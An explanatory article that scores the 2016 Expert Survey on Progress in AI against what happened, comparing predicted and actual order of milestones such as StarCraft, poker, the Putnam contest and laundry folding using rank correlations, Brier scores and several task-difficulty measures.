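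AlphaStar's win over MaNa in 2018 doesn't meet the survey's standard for StarCraft, which is beating the best players half the time. A year later AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players, but that doesn't meet the standard either. On this strict reading, the StarCraft forecast was more than four years too early.

The Putnam result is clearer. The contest gives American and Canadian undergraduates 12 problems worth ten points each. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student had scored 90.

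### Scoring the survey

The researchers expected poker first, then laundry, StarCraft, transcription and the Putnam contest. The actual order was StarCraft, poker, transcription and the Putnam contest, with laundry last because it has yet to happen. The squared rank differences add up to 16, so the correlation is 1 − 96 ÷ 120, or 0.2. Dating poker from the two-player win of January 2017 raises the correlation to 0.4. Leaving out laundry instead raises it from 0.2 to 0.8.

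Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, scored the researchers' forecasts much higher by judging all 32 milestones. He counted ten as met by February 2023, compared with the roughly nine that the researchers' probabilities implied.

He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.19, or 0.21 in another version of Levermore's article. If every date had been 1.5 times as far away, or 1.5 times as close, the score would have been about 0.26 or 0.27.

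Levermore tested the order by randomly shuffling the dates among the milestones. The score worsened to 0.31, so the researchers knew something about which tasks would come sooner. However, he tried only one shuffle, and his judgements of what AI had achieved were partly subjective.

Levermore's test was also too early to reveal the survey's largest error. In 2023 a low probability for the Putnam contest looked like a good forecast, because no AI system had yet come close to the best students. The researchers expected AI that routinely proves theorems fit for top journals to take even longer, 43.4 years. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, but the survey's standard requires an AI system to work autonomously and choose the theorems itself.

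By 2023 Levermore could already see that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing text and code, and slower in games and robotics.

### Which errors the measures would have avoided

A forecaster in 2016 could have used a difficulty measure instead of the survey. The table shows how each measure would have changed the survey's three largest errors, using the looser date for StarCraft.

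| Measure | Putnam, 24 years too late | Laundry, nearly five years too early | StarCraft, three and a half years too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-space size | No value | No value | Worse |
| Rating gap | No trend to extend | Would have raised doubts | Worse |
| Learning time | Repeated | Repeated | Repeated |
| Expert time | Mostly avoided, in hindsight | Repeated | No value |
| Computing power | Mostly avoided | Repeated | No separate date |

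State-space size would have made the StarCraft forecast worse. From chess in 1997 to Go in 2016, the size of the largest mastered game grew by 124 powers of ten in 19 years, or about 6.5 a year. StarCraft has at least 10²⁷⁰ possible states, 100 powers of ten more than Go, so at the same pace AI would have mastered it in 2031. AlphaStar learned from recordings of human games and then from playing against copies of itself, so it never had to search all those states.

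A forecast from the human range would also have missed StarCraft, because it would have used the time programs took to go from beginner to champion in draughts and chess, which implied a date after 2035. No program in 2016 scored well enough on the Putnam to show a trend in the gap between programs and people.

For laundry folding, the gap in speed between robots and people can stand in for a rating gap. Before SpeedFolding, robots took 10 to 20 minutes to fold one garment, while a person could fold a whole load in 20 minutes. Anyone who compared those figures in 2016 would have had good reason to doubt a forecast of less than six years. The researchers may have considered how easy folding is for people instead.

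On the common-sense reading of learning time, AI first masters the tasks that people learn fastest, so laundry comes first and the Putnam contest among the last, broadly as the survey predicted. The correlation between this prediction and the actual order of the five tasks is −0.67. On Moravec's reading, AI masters the tasks that people learn fastest last, which reverses the correlation to 0.67, well above the survey's 0.2. Moravec's reading has been right so far in putting laundry last, but it also puts the Putnam contest at about the same time as poker, six years too early.

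Expert time does best on the Putnam, where contestants get six hours for 12 problems, or half an hour each. In METR's original trend, the time horizon starts at two seconds with GPT-2 in February 2019 and doubles every 207 days. Reaching 30 minutes takes 9.8 doublings, which gives a date of September 2024. That is about 14 months too early, whereas the 2016 forecast was 24 years too late. But METR published its trend in 2025, so forecasters could not have used it in 2016.

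In May 2024 the same trend reaches 20 minutes, the time it takes to fold a load of laundry, but robots still fold more slowly than shop staff. By autumn 2026 AI could do software tasks of about 40 hours, 120 times as long. METR expects time horizons for different kinds of paid work to span several orders of magnitude, and the laundry example shows that forecasters need a separate trend for physical work.

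Computing power predicts the same date for every task. Moravec's 1998 estimate put cheap computers with the power of a brain in the 2020s, which fits the Putnam contest far better than 2050 does. But it would also put laundry in the 2020s, and hardware has turned out not to be what limits robots.

### What holds laundry back

None of the five measures in the table records how much error a task tolerates. Epoch AI notes that a robot crossing a room can be ten centimetres off course without harm, but a robot reaching for a glass can't. In its review, all three navigation tasks had reached at least pilot deployment, but only one of the 11 tasks that involve handling objects had. That task was warehouse picking, where the operator can arrange the building around the robot.

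Putting a key in a lock takes a person a second or two and no lessons, so it is trivial by both learning time and expert time. Epoch AI describes a robot that took about five times as long as a person, and its maker's robots succeeded about half the time across the household challenges that included the key. Clothes add another difficulty, because they change shape as soon as the robot picks up a corner, and a sleeve may be hidden or inside out.

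The 2016 researchers also missed this distinction. They expected a two-legged robot to beat the fastest human runners over five kilometres of city streets in 2028, about six years after robots could fold laundry. In 2026 a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record, on a track with a fixed finish line.
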